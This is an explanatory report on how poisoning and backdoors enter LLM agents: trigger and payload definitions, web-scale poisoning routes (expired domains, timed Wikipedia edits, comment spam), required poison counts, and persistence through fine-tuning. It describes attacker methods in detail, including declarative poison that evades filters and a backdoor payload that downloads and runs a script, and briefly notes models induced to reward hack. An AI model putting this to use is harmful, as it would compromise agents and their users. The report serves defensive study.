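# How poisoning and backdoors enter AI agents through pre-training, fine-tuning, retrieval and prompts

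## How an agent is built, and what poisoning and backdoors are

An AI agent is a language model that can use tools to act, for example by running commands, editing files, browsing the web or sending messages. Usually one organisation trains the model, and others supply the data, the documents it looks up, the tools and the written instructions. Poisoning and backdoors are attacks on these parts. In a poisoning attack, someone plants material where a model will train on it or where an agent will look things up. A backdoor is a hidden rule that makes the agent do what the attacker wants when a particular input appears, and the agent behaves normally until then. Poisoning is one common way to create a backdoor, but each can exist without the other.

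A command-line coding assistant is an example of an agent. The user types a request in a terminal, such as "find out why this program's tests fail," and the assistant carries it out by running commands on the user's machine.

### From web text to weights

The model inside the assistant is a very large set of numbers, called weights, which determine what text it produces from a given input. Training adjusts these weights. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) built a small command-line assistant from scratch, so their work shows every stage of the process. The figures below are for the largest of their three models, which has four billion weights.

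| Stage | Training material | Amount | Time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pre-training | Web pages from FineWeb, a public text collection | 100 billion tokens | 4.5 days |
| Supervised fine-tuning | Terminal tasks, general instructions and safe replies | about 150,000 examples | 7.7 hours |
| Preference training | Pairs of better and worse replies | 9,369 pairs | 25 minutes |
| Reinforcement learning | Terminal tasks that a program can check | 200 tasks | 9 hours |

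In pre-training, the model repeatedly predicts the next token (a word or a piece of one), and the training program adjusts the weights each time to make the actual next token more probable. The resulting model can continue a text but hasn't learned the format of a conversation, and it scores about zero on terminal tasks. Supervised fine-tuning uses the same kind of prediction on a much smaller set of requests with good answers, which teaches the model the format of chats and commands. Preference training then raises the probability of the better reply in each pair relative to the worse one. In reinforcement learning, the model makes 16 attempts at each task, a program scores them, and training shifts the weights toward the attempts that scored better than the rest.

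Few developers go through all of this. *Malice in Agentland* (Boisvert, Puri and colleagues, 2025) describes a shorter route, in which the developer downloads a base model from a public repository, gathers traces and fine-tunes the model on them. A trace is a record of what an agent observed and did at each step. Developers can buy traces, pay people to produce them, or record a stronger "teacher" model working in some environment.

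### What the agent reads while it works

After training, the weights stay fixed while the assistant works. Everything else that shapes its behaviour arrives as text in its prompt, much of it before the user types anything. In *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, Bolin (2026) describes the prompt of OpenAI's Codex CLI, a widely available assistant of this type. It includes a system prompt with general instructions, a list of tools with plain-language descriptions, a note on which folders the assistant may write to and when it must ask permission, any further instructions from the developer or user, and the current folder. According to InfoQ (2026), the prompt also includes AGENTS.md, a file of instructions for agents in the project. *How the Codex CLI Agentic Loop Works in Detail* (2026) also lists instructions from skills, which are packages of written guidance, sometimes with code, that a user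 installs to extend an agent.

The model then either answers or requests a tool call. If it requests a call, the surrounding program runs it, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. This loop may repeat hundreds of times for one request. The contents of every file the assistant opens therefore become part of its input. Some tools come from outside suppliers through servers that follow the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting tools to models. Such a server can change its list of tools during a session.

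An agent also receives text from retrieval and memory. In retrieval augmentation, a search system picks documents relevant to the request and adds them to the prompt before the model responds, so a developer can change the information available to the system without retraining the model. Memory works in much the same way, but the stored material is notes from the agent's earlier sessions.

Weights and run-time text differ in who can write to them and how long the damage from an attack lasts. Every copy of a model shares the same weights, and nobody can find a rule by reading them. The prompt is ordinary text that an operator can log and inspect, and it varies from one session to the next. The model uses both at once when it acts. Labels in the prompt give the system's instructions more weight than the user's, but they don't guarantee that the model will follow that priority. Vassilev, Oprea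 and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, the taxonomy of the US standards institute NIST, trace many weaknesses of language-model applications to instructions and data reaching the model through one channel.

### Poisoning, backdoor, trigger, payload

Vassilev and colleagues use "poisoning" only for interference with training. Writers on agents often use it more broadly. *From Prompt Injections to Protocol Exploits* (Ferrag, Tihanyi and colleagues, 2025), a survey of attacks on agents, also applies the word to retrieval and memory. The broader sense suits agents better because, whether the target is training data, retrieval or memory, the attacker plants text in a store that someone else's system later uses.

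A backdoor has two parts. The trigger is the input that activates it, and the payload is the harmful output or action that follows. A chatbot's payload can only be text, but the coding assistant's can be a command that downloads and runs a program from the attacker's server. Hu and colleagues studied this payload. The attacker can replace the program on the server at any time without changing the command. Boisvert and colleagues used a tool call that sends the user's private data to an outside address. The trigger may be in the user's request or in something the agent reads later, such as a web page. *Watch Out for Your Agents! Investigating Backdoor Threats to LLM-Based Agents* (2024) classifies attacks on agents partly by where the trigger appears.

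Boisvert and colleagues also give a formal statement. Let *o* be the observation, meaning everything the agent has in front of it at a given step. A policy π assigns to each observation a probability for every possible action. Write π⋆ for the normal policy, π† for the malicious one and *t* for the trigger. The backdoored agent then follows

π(*o*) = π†(*o*) if *t* ∈ *o*,

π(*o*) = π⋆(*o*) otherwise.

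The upper line describes the harm and the lower line describes the concealment, and an attacker needs both. Together they describe the attacker's ideal, but real backdoors misfire, and many act on only some of the inputs that contain the trigger. For an agent, *o* can include the whole history. Codex normally repeats that history in each new prompt, so a trigger that entered at the third step is still in the observation at the thirtieth, unless the program has condensed the history in between.

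The rule does not have to be in the model's weights. A skill that instructs the agent to act differently whenever a certain file name appears would produce the same behaviour, even if the model were clean. Most research has dealt with rules in the weights, though, and how those can exist is less obvious. One can picture two networks, one that does the normal task and another that detects the trigger and overrides the first. An attacker usually cannot add a second network, so training has to build the detection and override into the weights of the first. Poisoned examples do this by pairing the trigger with the payload. If the trigger is rare, clean examples almost never contain it, so very little in them directly counteracts the rule.

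*BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) showed that a company that trains a model for a customer, or offers one for download, could hide a backdoor in it. For example, a street-sign classifier could be trained to read a stop sign as a speed limit when it has a sticker on it. *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2017) showed that an attacker who has no control over training and no knowledge of the model can still plant a backdoor in a face-recognition system by slipping a few dozen samples into its training data.

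### Prompt injection, jailbreaks and malicious files

Prompt injection is text that an agent reads while working and wrongly treats as instructions, such as a line hidden in a web page that directs it to send a file somewhere. Like a trigger, it is text that arrives at run time and leads to a harmful action. Testing the same text on a clean model can distinguish the two. An injection states the attacker's instructions, so it may work on any agent that reads it. A trigger need not mention the payload and should have no effect on a clean model. Hu and colleagues' unpoisoned models never produced the payload, with or without the trigger.

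A prompt injection can become the trigger for a backdoor. Boisvert and colleagues trained agents on traces in which a teacher had obeyed an injected instruction, and the wording of the injection then served as the trigger. On one benchmark, the agent obeyed the injection 17% of the time before this training and 100% of the time afterwards.

In a jailbreak, the user words a request to get around the restrictions on what a model will produce. The user is therefore the attacker in a jailbreak, but often the victim of a backdoor. The two categories overlap when a backdoor's payload is to remove those restrictions. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, planted a backdoor of this kind, and anyone who knows the trigger for one can use it to jailbreak the model.

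Downloaded model files can also contain ordinary malware. Some file formats for weights can hold program code, which the computer runs when it opens the file, before the model processes any text. Security scanners look for such code, but they can't detect a backdoor in the weights, because it consists of the same sort of numbers as the rest of the model. Vassilev and colleagues therefore recommend scanning for some supply-chain risks but hold that detecting a poisoned model requires new methods.

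### Two cases that strain the definitions

Suppose the coding assistant has learned from poisoned data to recommend one company's software library whatever the question. This is poisoning without a backdoor, because there is no trigger. Chen and colleagues observed that most earlier poisoning research studied attacks that also had no trigger and were meant only to make a model worse overall. An attack without a trigger is harder to conceal, but perhaps less so than one would expect. Almost any test will reveal a general decline in quality, but a preference for one library shows up only if somebody counts the recommendations.

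A bias may also be limited to one subject, such as weaker code whenever a request involves encryption. The subject then works as a trigger, and the formula applies again. Whether this counts as a backdoor seems to depend on how narrow the condition is, and there is no agreed threshold.

A trigger made of ordinary text causes a different difficulty, because the classic trigger is a rare string that nobody types by accident. NIST's glossary entry for the related term "trojan" even requires the trigger to be rare in normal operation. Hu and colleagues also tested file paths that contain a particular company's name. Such paths hardly ever occur on most computers, but they may be everywhere on that company's own machines, so the attacker can activate the backdoor there without planting any text at run time. This is still a backdoor, because a hidden rule separates two kinds of input, but "*t*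 ∈ *o*" has to be read loosely. Gu and colleagues' more general formulation covers this case with a function that equals 1 for every input with some property the attacker chose and 0 for all others. Containing a path with the company's name is such a property.

### How researchers measure an attack

Attack success rate is the share of triggered test cases in which the payload appears, but studies count it differently. Boisvert and colleagues count a task when the agent makes the malicious call with the attacker's address. Hu and colleagues count a response that contains the malicious command, without running it. They also let the agent respond 32 times to each prompt. For the same four-billion-weight model, with the company-name trigger, the payload appeared in 50.9% of single responses, and 92.7% of prompts produced it at least once in 32 tries. The higher figure matters if the agent will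 meet the trigger many times and the attacker needs only one success. The two figures together show that the success rate varied between prompts. If each try had an independent 50.9% chance of success, fewer than one prompt in a billion would fail to produce the payload in 32 tries, but about 7% failed.

False triggering is the share of clean cases in which the payload appears anyway. An attacker wants this close to zero, since a backdoor that fires at random soon attracts attention. Souly and colleagues test for it with inputs that have no trigger and, as a harder test, with inputs that contain a string similar to the trigger. The measure is harder to define when the trigger is ordinary text, because an innocent user may happen to have a matching file path, which makes their request both clean and triggered.

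Task success is the share of tasks the agent completes correctly. Boisvert and colleagues call an attack stealthy when task success and attack success are both high. Of these measures, a developer who suspects nothing would normally check only task success, and a small calculation shows that it reveals little about whether there is an attack.

Take a test of 1,000 ordinary tasks, of which a clean assistant completes 600. A second assistant has a backdoor but is otherwise identical. Its trigger turns up by chance in one ordinary task in 100,000, and, to make detection as easy as possible, assume that it fails every such task. Its expected score is

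0.99999 × 60% + 0.00001 × 0% = 59.9994%.

The gap is 0.0006 of a percentage point, while chance moves the score on a test of this size by about 1.5 points. In 99 tests out of 100 the trigger never comes up, and the two assistants are then indistinguishable, as the lower line of the formula shows. A tester would need about 300,000 tasks for a 95% chance of meeting the trigger even once, and would then have to notice one odd failure among about 120,000 ordinary ones. The attacker doesn't have to wait for the trigger to come up by chance, because they can place it in front of the victim.

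Gu and colleagues made the same point about a customer who accepts a model if it reaches an agreed accuracy on private test data. The backdoored model passes, even though the attacker has never seen the data. Experiments support this. Hu and colleagues' poisoned assistants did about as well on clean tasks as the unpoisoned ones, and *BackdoorAgent* (2026), a benchmark of attacks on agents, also concludes that strong clean performance does not imply robustness. A test that contained the trigger could expose the backdoor, but the tester would have to guess the trigger. Even if they knew that it was a string of ten characters drawn from a set of a hundred, there would be 10²⁰ candidates.

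## How poisoned text gets into pre-training data, and how much is needed

Most pre-training text comes from the public web, so an attacker can try to poison it without any access to the developer's systems. A published page enters the training set only if a crawler, a program that collects web pages, visits it and the developer's filters keep it. Most early research on poisoning assumed that the attacker's examples were already in the data. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) gave the first practical demonstration that an outsider could get them into web-scale datasets.

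### Expired domains and Wikipedia snapshots

Many large image datasets are published as lists of web addresses with captions, because of storage costs, privacy and copyright, and each user downloads the images separately. Some of these addresses are on domains that have since expired. Anyone can buy such a domain and put a different picture at the old address, and everyone who downloads the dataset afterwards receives the new picture with the old caption. Carlini and colleagues calculated that $60 would have bought control of 0.01% of LAION-400M, a list of about 400 million images. New datasets have the same weakness. COYO-700M took nearly a year to compile, and on the day of its release 0.1% of its images were already on expired domains that cost less than $1,000 in total.

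To find out whether people still downloaded these lists, the researchers bought six expired domains from each of ten datasets and logged the requests. Their server returned only error messages, but they could have poisoned more than 800 downloads in six months. In a separate test on their own machines, they trained a model on a copy of LAION-400M in which they had replaced 1,000 images for each of ten target pictures. The model gave 60% of the targets the label the researchers had chosen, even though 1,000 images are 0.00025% of the dataset.

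Buying domains works only against datasets that don't store their own content, so it matters more for models that train on images than for those that train only on text. For text, Carlini and colleagues studied Wikipedia, which developers train on using periodic snapshots. Editors usually revert vandalism within minutes, but a snapshot preserves whatever an article contained when it was copied. The copying program starts on fixed dates and goes through the articles in a fixed order at a steady pace, so an attacker can usually predict within about half an hour when it will reach a given article. Roughly a third of reversions take longer than an hour. The researchers therefore estimated that well-timed edits could get into the snapshot for 6.5% of English articles. For other languages, the median was 8.2% and the highest figure was 25.3%, partly because smaller Wikipedias have more predictable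 snapshots.

They made no edits and worked only from the public edit history. Their estimate leaves out limits on how fast one user can edit and bans on suspicious addresses, which they expected to keep a real attacker below 6.5%. They also checked two of the datasets for signs that someone had already used the expired-domain attack. The only domain that fitted the pattern belonged to a speculator who was showing advertisements.

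Both weaknesses have fixes. The maintainer of an image list can publish a cryptographic hash of each image, a short code that changes if the file changes at all, and users can then discard any image that doesn't match. Six datasets added hashes after the researchers contacted their maintainers. However, this check also discards many harmless images, because websites often resize or recompress them. Of the 3.3 million images in one older dataset, 2.9 million were still online but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. Wikipedia could copy its articles in random order, or hold each snapshot for a day and apply moderators' corrections before releasing it. The researchers estimate that editors revert 50% of vandalism within five minutes and about 90% within a day.

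These fixes don't work for Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that supplies most of the text in many training sets. Common Crawl has no moderators and no trusted original to compare each page with, and web pages have no normal amount of change between visits.

### Comments on other people's pages

Wikipedia makes up only 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, a public pre-training collection, while 97% come from Common Crawl. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) therefore studies comment sections as a way to get poisoned text into the rest of the web. The attacker is an ordinary web user with software that posts comments automatically. The attacker doesn't own the pages, doesn't know which ones a crawler will visit and has no access to the developer's data.

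They estimate the probability that one attempted comment ends up in the training set as a product of three terms, where the bar means "given that":

P(include) = P(injectable) × P(captured | injectable) × P(not filtered | injectable and captured).

A page is injectable if the attacker can place text on it. The text is captured if it remains after software strips out menus and other clutter to reduce the page to plain text. It then has to pass the developer's filters. The table shows how many of a million pages that an attacker tries to poison remain after each stage, with filtering split into its three steps.

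| Step | Share that passes | Pages left of 1,000,000 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The page has a comment section | 3.4% | 34,000 |
| The comment appears in the extracted text | 71.9% | 24,400 |
| The page passes rules on length, symbols, repetition and blocked addresses | 28.8% | 7,000 |
| The page passes the English-language filter | 40.4% | 2,800 |
| The page passes the quality classifier | 47.1% | 1,300 |

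The three filters together let through 5.5% of pages, so the full product is 0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055, or about 0.13%.

The first figure comes from a scan of 181,857 pages in a late-2025 Common Crawl release. For the others, Graf and colleagues took stored pages that already had comments, replaced those comments with question-and-answer pairs averaging 37.5 words, and ran the pages through the extraction and filtering tools used for Dolma 3. They posted nothing on real websites, so the estimate doesn't account for spam filters, moderators who delete comments, or the chance that the crawler never returns to the page. It also assumes the attacker can post in every comment section. They separately found that only about 23% of pages with comments let people post without an account. If an attacker could use only those, the 0.13% would fall to about 0.03%. Other developers' filters could raise or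 lower the figure.

The wording of the comment made little difference. Pages with their original comments passed the filters 7.2% of the time, compared with 5.5% for poisoned pages. The researchers also had GPT-4.1 rewrite poisoned comments over several rounds, with feedback on which had survived, but the survival rate did not significantly improve. This is probably because the filters score a page as a whole, and most of its text comes from the site's owner. The attacker benefits from the quality of the surrounding page but can do little to improve the odds of passing.

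Advertisements fail as a way to get text into training data, even though an advertiser can buy space on thousands of sites at once. Among more than a million advertising slots in Common Crawl pages, none contained a text advertisement. About 93% were empty placeholders, because an advertisement loads only when a browser runs the page's code. When the researchers loaded 10,000 pages in a real browser, most slots filled, but usually inside a separate frame whose contents a text extractor can't read. The little text that did appear came from the advertising platforms, not from advertisers.

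### From percentages to counts

Researchers used to measure the amount of poisoned text an attacker needs as a share of the training set. In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) poisoned 0.1% of the tokens, which is a billion tokens for every trillion. They found that 0.001% was enough for the simplest attack, in which the model produces gibberish when it sees a trigger. If the share is what matters, larger models should be safer, because they train on more text and the attacker has to write more. However, Zhang and colleagues trained models of every size on the same 100 billion tokens, so their experiment couldn't show whether the share or the absolute amount matters.

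Souly and colleagues varied the number of poisoned documents independently of model size and the amount of training text. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights on about 20 tokens per weight, a common rule for using computing power efficiently. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training set at random positions and repeated every combination three times, for 72 models in all.

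The payload was again gibberish. Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by the trigger and then random tokens. The researchers chose this payload partly because they could measure its effect after pre-training alone. They gave each model the opening of an ordinary text, with and without the trigger, and measured the perplexity of the continuation, which is high when text is hard to predict. An increase in perplexity of 50 meant the text was visibly degraded.

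With 250 documents, the increase exceeded 200 at every model size, but with 100 the attack failed. The 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training tokens and 0.0035% of the smallest model's, a share about 20 times as large, yet the effect was much the same. If the attacker had needed 0.1% of the tokens, the largest model would have required about 155,000 documents of the same length.

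A second experiment supports this. Souly and colleagues resumed the training of Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion weights, and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. They varied the poisoned share from 0.1% to 5%, and success depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model was trained on. But more poisoned examples were needed when many of them were in the same batch, the group of examples used for a single update of the weights. The researchers suspect that learning the rule takes a certain number of separate updates, but they did not test this directly.

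The extra clean text dilutes the poison little, perhaps partly because the trigger is rare in clean text. Souly and colleagues also point out that larger models learn from fewer examples, which would offset some of the dilution. Larger training sets therefore help an attacker, because they offer more places to put poison while the required amount stays about the same.

It is easy to read too much into the well-known number 250. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) objects that producing gibberish is very different from stealing data, and that the largest model tested was much smaller than frontier models. Souly and colleagues leave open whether more complex behaviour needs more poison, and they do not claim that their backdoors would survive later training.

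Some evidence suggests that an agent's payload needs more poisoned documents. When Hu and colleagues planted their download command in 2,500 documents, the model produced it on only 1.4% of triggered prompts, even with 32 tries at each. With 200 times as many documents and the same trigger, a comparable model produced it on 20%. These were finished agents, so later training may have weakened the backdoor, and the low-dose result comes from a single run. Still, 250 documents is better understood as a measurement for one very simple payload than as a general threshold. The more important finding is that the number needed for that payload hardly grew with model size.

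### How many pages an attacker would have to try

The two lines of research can be combined. If an attacker needs *n* poisoned documents in the final training set, and each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, the expected number of attempts is *n*/*p*:

250 / 0.0013 ≈ 190,000 pages.

Graf and colleagues think automated posting could reach even a million pages. Of the 190,000 pages, 96.6% have no comment section, so an attacker who checked for one first would need to post only about 6,300 comments.

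The figure is optimistic for the attacker in another respect, because it combines results from two different kinds of poison. Souly and colleagues put documents averaging 1,680 tokens directly into the training data, without filtering. Graf and colleagues used comments of about 50 tokens each, written in fluent English. If the total amount of poisoned text matters rather than the number of documents, the attacker would need about 8,400 surviving comments to match the 420,000 tokens in 250 documents. That would mean trying more than six million pages and posting over 200,000 comments. Neither team tested which of the two matters. Much longer comments might close the gap, but moderators and filters would presumably be more likely to catch a long block of gibberish.

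Pages in less widely used languages may be easier targets because those languages have less text, so the same number of comments makes up a larger share of it. Graf and colleagues warn that this could put developers of non-English models at greater risk.

### Poison that never states its trigger

In all the attacks described so far, the poisoned text contains the behaviour the attacker wants, so a developer who learned the trigger could search the corpus for it and find the source. That search would fail against the attack in *Winter Soldier* (Bouaziz, Usunier and colleagues, 2025), which taught models to associate a secret prompt with a secret response when neither appeared anywhere in the training data.

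Their method relies on how training changes the weights. Any piece of text pushes the weights in some direction, known as its gradient. Two quite different texts can push in nearly the same direction, and training on one then has some of the effect of training on the other. The attacker first computes the gradient that the secret pair would produce, using a model of their own, and then searches for a poisoned text *x* that maximises

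cos(*g*(secret), *g*(*x*)),

where *g* is the gradient and the cosine equals 1 when the two directions are identical. The search is difficult because text consists of separate tokens and can't change smoothly. The researchers therefore worked with probabilities over tokens at each position, adjusted those gradually, and drew actual tokens from them at the end.

They trained new models of 135 million, 360 million and 1.4 billion weights from scratch on data in which less than 0.005% of the tokens were poisoned. In the largest model, the tokens of the secret responses were among the 20 most probable continuations so often that the odds of this happening by chance were below 1 in 10⁵⁵. This is overwhelming evidence that the model learned something about the secret, but it doesn't show that the model reliably writes the response. The purpose was also benign, since the owner of a dataset could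 use such a secret to check whether somebody had trained a model on that dataset. An attacker would want the model to produce the response reliably, and putting the secret prompt and response directly into the data worked better than this indirect method.

The method has practical drawbacks too. The attacker must train a model and know the target's tokenizer, the scheme that cuts text into tokens. More seriously, the poisoned text reads as gibberish. An existing quality classifier run by Bouaziz and colleagues marked every sample as low quality, so the poison was conspicuous even though a search would not find the trigger. Hu and colleagues' poison read as ordinary technical prose but stated the rule openly. Text that hides the rule and also reads naturally would be much harder to find, and neither team produced it.

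### What filters can and cannot catch

Developers built corpus filters to remove bad writing, so these filters also catch poison made of random characters or heavy repetition, at least when it fills most of a document. Removing duplicates helps against an attacker who publishes the same page many times. Deduplication had no effect in Graf and colleagues' experiment, probably because each comment was on a different page and the filter compared whole documents.

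Some developers now also use a language model to rewrite web text in cleaner prose before training. This destroys some kinds of poison, although it is not a security measure. Graf and colleagues rewrote between 257 and 310 poisoned documents of each of four types. Gibberish survived in 1.2% of the documents containing it, and an attack that depends on repeating the user's words survived in 1.0%. For a jailbreak backdoor, the harmful content survived in 70% but the trigger string in only 6.7%, so a model could no longer learn the connection between the two from most of the documents. False claims that one company's products were better than another's survived in 65.3%.

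Rewriting therefore works best against rare, artificial strings and worst against plain assertions. This is a concern for agents because a rule stated in fluent prose about an ordinary-looking file path resembles a false claim much more than it resembles a rare string. More of it would probably survive rewriting, although nobody tested this here.

The small amount of poison an attacker needs makes filtering harder still. Hu and colleagues argue that a filter needs near-perfect recall, meaning that it must catch almost every poisoned document. If 250 documents are enough and a filter removes 99% of the poison, an attacker can still succeed by getting 25,000 poisoned documents into the data before filtering. That hundredfold increase may well deter someone who has to post each comment on a different site, but the attack remains possible. False alarms matter less, since a developer with billions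 of documents can discard some good ones. It is harder to find any feature that separates well-written poison from ordinary text.

For this reason, the measures that Graf and colleagues propose depend more on where text came from than on how it reads. Extraction software could recognise comment sections and remove them or filter them separately, so that a good article no longer helps a bad comment pass the quality classifier. Developers could also give less weight to pages that accept posts without an account, or compare successive crawls of a page and treat new user text as riskier. The researchers did not test these measures. Removing comments looks the most promising, because only 3.4% of pages have them, although it would also discard some useful discussion. Comparing crawls would probably flag many harmless pages, since busy sites constantly receive new comments.

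Website operators can also require accounts, limit how fast one person can post, and moderate repetitive comments. A few software suppliers could make a large difference, because about 85% of the pages with comments used WordPress, a program for running websites.

None of this stops attackers who publish poison on their own websites. For the open web, Carlini and colleagues suggest trusting material only if it appears on many independent sites, which would force an attacker to control many of them. This works better for captions and widely reported facts than for most writing, which appears in one place. Souly and colleagues point out that developers have an advantage because the attacker must commit to the poisoned text before the developer inspects the data and the trained model. To use this advantage, a developer has to keep the exact training data and a record of where each document came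 from.

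## Whether pre-training poison survives into a working agent

A base model that has picked up an attacker's rule goes through further training stages before it becomes an agent. Those stages mostly use data that an outsider can't reach, and they might erase the rule.

### Text attacks that outlived chat training

Zhang and colleagues ran the first direct test of whether pre-training poison survives later training in 2024. They pre-trained models of five sizes, from 604 million to 7 billion weights, and poisoned 0.1% of the data with invented chats between a user and an assistant. They then turned the models into chatbots with supervised fine-tuning and preference training, both on clean data. They counted an attack as persistent if the finished chatbot still behaved measurably differently from an unpoisoned one.

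Three of the four attacks persisted. Models with the gibberish backdoor produced nonsense for up to 100% of prompts that contained the trigger. Another backdoor made the model repeat its prompt, which could expose private instructions. In all but the smallest model, this backdoor leaked more text than a handwritten attack extracted from clean models. The third attack had no trigger and made the model favour one product over a competitor, or a false fact over a true one.

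The jailbreak backdoor didn't persist. When the trigger followed a harmful request, the poisoned chatbots gave unsafe answers about as often as clean ones. The trigger still had some effect, because it often made the poisoned chatbots produce incoherent text. Zhang and colleagues suspect that their models were too weak to answer such requests coherently. Alternatively, safety training, which targets these requests, may have removed the harmful answers but not the reaction to the trigger.

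Only the gibberish attack was tested at poison rates below 0.1%. It worked about as well at 0.01% as at 0.1%, and at 0.001% it still survived the later training.

A year later, Souly and colleagues still considered the evidence on persistence inconclusive. Their own experiment covered only further pre-training. They poisoned Pythia with three different mixtures of poisoned and clean text until the switch to German worked nearly 100% of the time, then continued training on clean text for at least 1,700 more steps. The backdoor weakened slowly and at a different speed for each mixture, so the success rate just after poisoning is a poor guide to how long a backdoor will last.

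### From a poisoned corpus to a command-line agent

Gibberish is an easy payload because any nonsense will do. Making a backdoored agent produce one particular command is harder, because the attacker may never have seen the required format and later training teaches the agent to produce quite different commands.

In October 2026, Hu and colleagues tested whether pre-training poison survives in their command-line assistant, which they built in sizes of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion weights using the design of Qwen3, a family of open-weight models. At their main poison rate of 0.1%, the pre-training corpus contained about 500,000 poisoned documents. All the later training data was clean. They assumed an attacker who could get text into the corpus but knew nothing about the model, its chat format or its later training. They trained each poisoned version three times with different random seeds.

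They compared two ways of writing the poison. A demonstration is an invented conversation in which the user's message contains the trigger and the assistant replies with the malicious command. Zhang and colleagues had used this kind. A declaration uses ordinary technical writing to state, as a fact, the rule linking the trigger to the command. For example, a programmer's note on a routine repair mentions in passing that a step at a certain file path now runs the command.

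They also compared two triggers. One was a rare string, which the attacker has to plant somewhere the agent will read it. The other was the file paths with a company's name, which the company's own staff may well type unprompted.

The table shows the share of about 1,000 test prompts for which the finished agents produced the command at least once in 32 tries. The last column shows the share of individual answers that contain the command.

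| Trigger and poison | 0.6 billion | 1.7 billion | 4 billion | 4 billion, single answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Company path, declarations | 13.1% | 51.9% | 92.7% | 50.9% |
| Company path, demonstrations | 0.0% | 0.3% | 3.2% | 0.1% |
| Rare string, declarations | 2.1% | 4.0% | 10.5% | 1.8% |
| Rare string, demonstrations | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Allowing 32 attempts makes the smaller models look more dangerous than they are in a single attempt. With declarations and the company path, only 10.9% of single answers from the 1.7-billion-parameter model contained the command, and 0.7% from the 0.6-billion-parameter model. For the rare string at 4 billion parameters, all the successes came from about a tenth of the prompts, so an attacker gains little by retrying any of the other prompts.

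The backdoor was often barely visible before clean fine-tuning. With declarations and the company path, it worked on an average of 30.2% of prompts in the 4-billion-weight base models, but the three runs ranged from 1.3% to 85.0%. The average rose to 92.0% after supervised fine-tuning and was 91.3% after preference training and 92.7% after reinforcement learning. A base model with a low score may therefore already contain the rule, and clean fine-tuning makes the backdoor usable by teaching the model to answer requests with commands.

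Preference training may have changed little because its examples covered safe conversation, not terminal commands. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026), clean preference training with the same method had a much larger effect, deactivating a backdoor planted during supervised fine-tuning.

The control tests link the command to the poison. Unpoisoned models never produced it. After fine-tuning, the poisoned models never produced it on a standard set of 300 terminal requests, and produced it in at most 0.06% of answers when the researchers removed the rare string from the prompts used to test that trigger. A separate model judged that 98.5% of the commands triggered by the company path, and 93.7% of those triggered by the rare string, would, as written, have downloaded and run the attacker's script.

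The two triggers are harder to compare because they appeared in different kinds of requests. The company paths appeared in requests to set something up, and downloading and running an installer is a natural way to do that. The rare string appeared alongside unrelated tasks, such as finding files. The researchers excluded requests to download or install things from the rare-string test because such requests might act as triggers on their own. Some of the gap between 92.7% and 10.5% may come from the requests rather than the triggers.

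The controls also don't include a setup request with another company's path, so it is unclear how much the backdoor depends on the company's name. It does work on paths that weren't in the poison, with a success rate of 92.0% after supervised fine-tuning, compared with 92.2% on paths that were. The uncertainty about the name hardly matters for the targeted company, because its staff will make setup requests that contain its name anyway.

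### Why declarations lasted longer

Hu and colleagues suggest that demonstrations train a model to reply in a certain way to a certain kind of message, while declarations teach it to believe a claim about which command a situation requires. On this account, clean fine-tuning could easily overwrite the habit learned from demonstrations, because it contains many ordinary replies to similar messages. Fine-tuning on terminal tasks shows the model how to use its tools, but contains nothing that contradicts the belief learned from declarations.

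Other experiments make this plausible. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) found that fine-tuning on invented documents often, but not always, makes a model genuinely believe what they state. Their Llama model rated documents on many of the topics as very likely machine-written, yet training on them still changed its beliefs. Training on descriptions can also affect behavior. In *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, Hu, Wright and colleagues trained models on texts that discussed reward hacking, which means getting a high score without doing the task as intended. The texts contained no demonstrations, but training on them could still increase or decrease how often the models did it.

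Two other differences may explain why the declarations lasted better than the demonstrations. The demonstrations used 32 public chat formats, none of which the finished agent used, so the models may have learned the rule only for those formats. Zhang and colleagues' gibberish backdoor survived the same mismatch, but gibberish needs no particular format. The declarations were also more varied, with 50 writing styles compared with 20 for the demonstrations. Hu and colleagues didn't test these differences separately. The declarations are also harder to filter out than the demonstrations.

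### With less poison

A poison rate of 0.1% is hard to reach. If about 0.13% of attempted comments reach the training set, as estimated in the previous section, an attacker would need nearly 400 million attempts to insert 500,000 documents.

Hu and colleagues therefore trained two more models with 4 billion weights on less poison, using declarations and the rare string. With 50,000 poisoned documents, the finished agent produced the command on 0.8% of prompts in 32 tries, lower than the 1.4% with 2,500 documents. Each figure comes from a single run, so the difference is probably noise.

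The 1.4% corresponds to about 14 prompts out of 1,000, and to 0.07% of individual answers. The same agent never produced the command on these tasks without the trigger, which suggests that a weak form of the backdoor had survived. The figure had been only 0.3% before reinforcement learning. With 250 documents, the number that was enough for Souly and colleagues' gibberish attack, none of five runs produced the command.

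These results provide little evidence about how much poison the strongest attack needs. At 4 billion weights, Hu and colleagues tested the company path with only two amounts of poison, 250 documents and about 500,000.

### Do larger models keep more of the poison?

With the company path and declarations, the lowest result from the three runs at 4 billion weights (87.9%) was higher than the highest at 1.7 billion (83.5%). The rare string showed the same trend less clearly, with overlapping ranges. Hu and colleagues suggest that larger models better retain a rarely seen association through later training, and expect frontier models to be at least as vulnerable.

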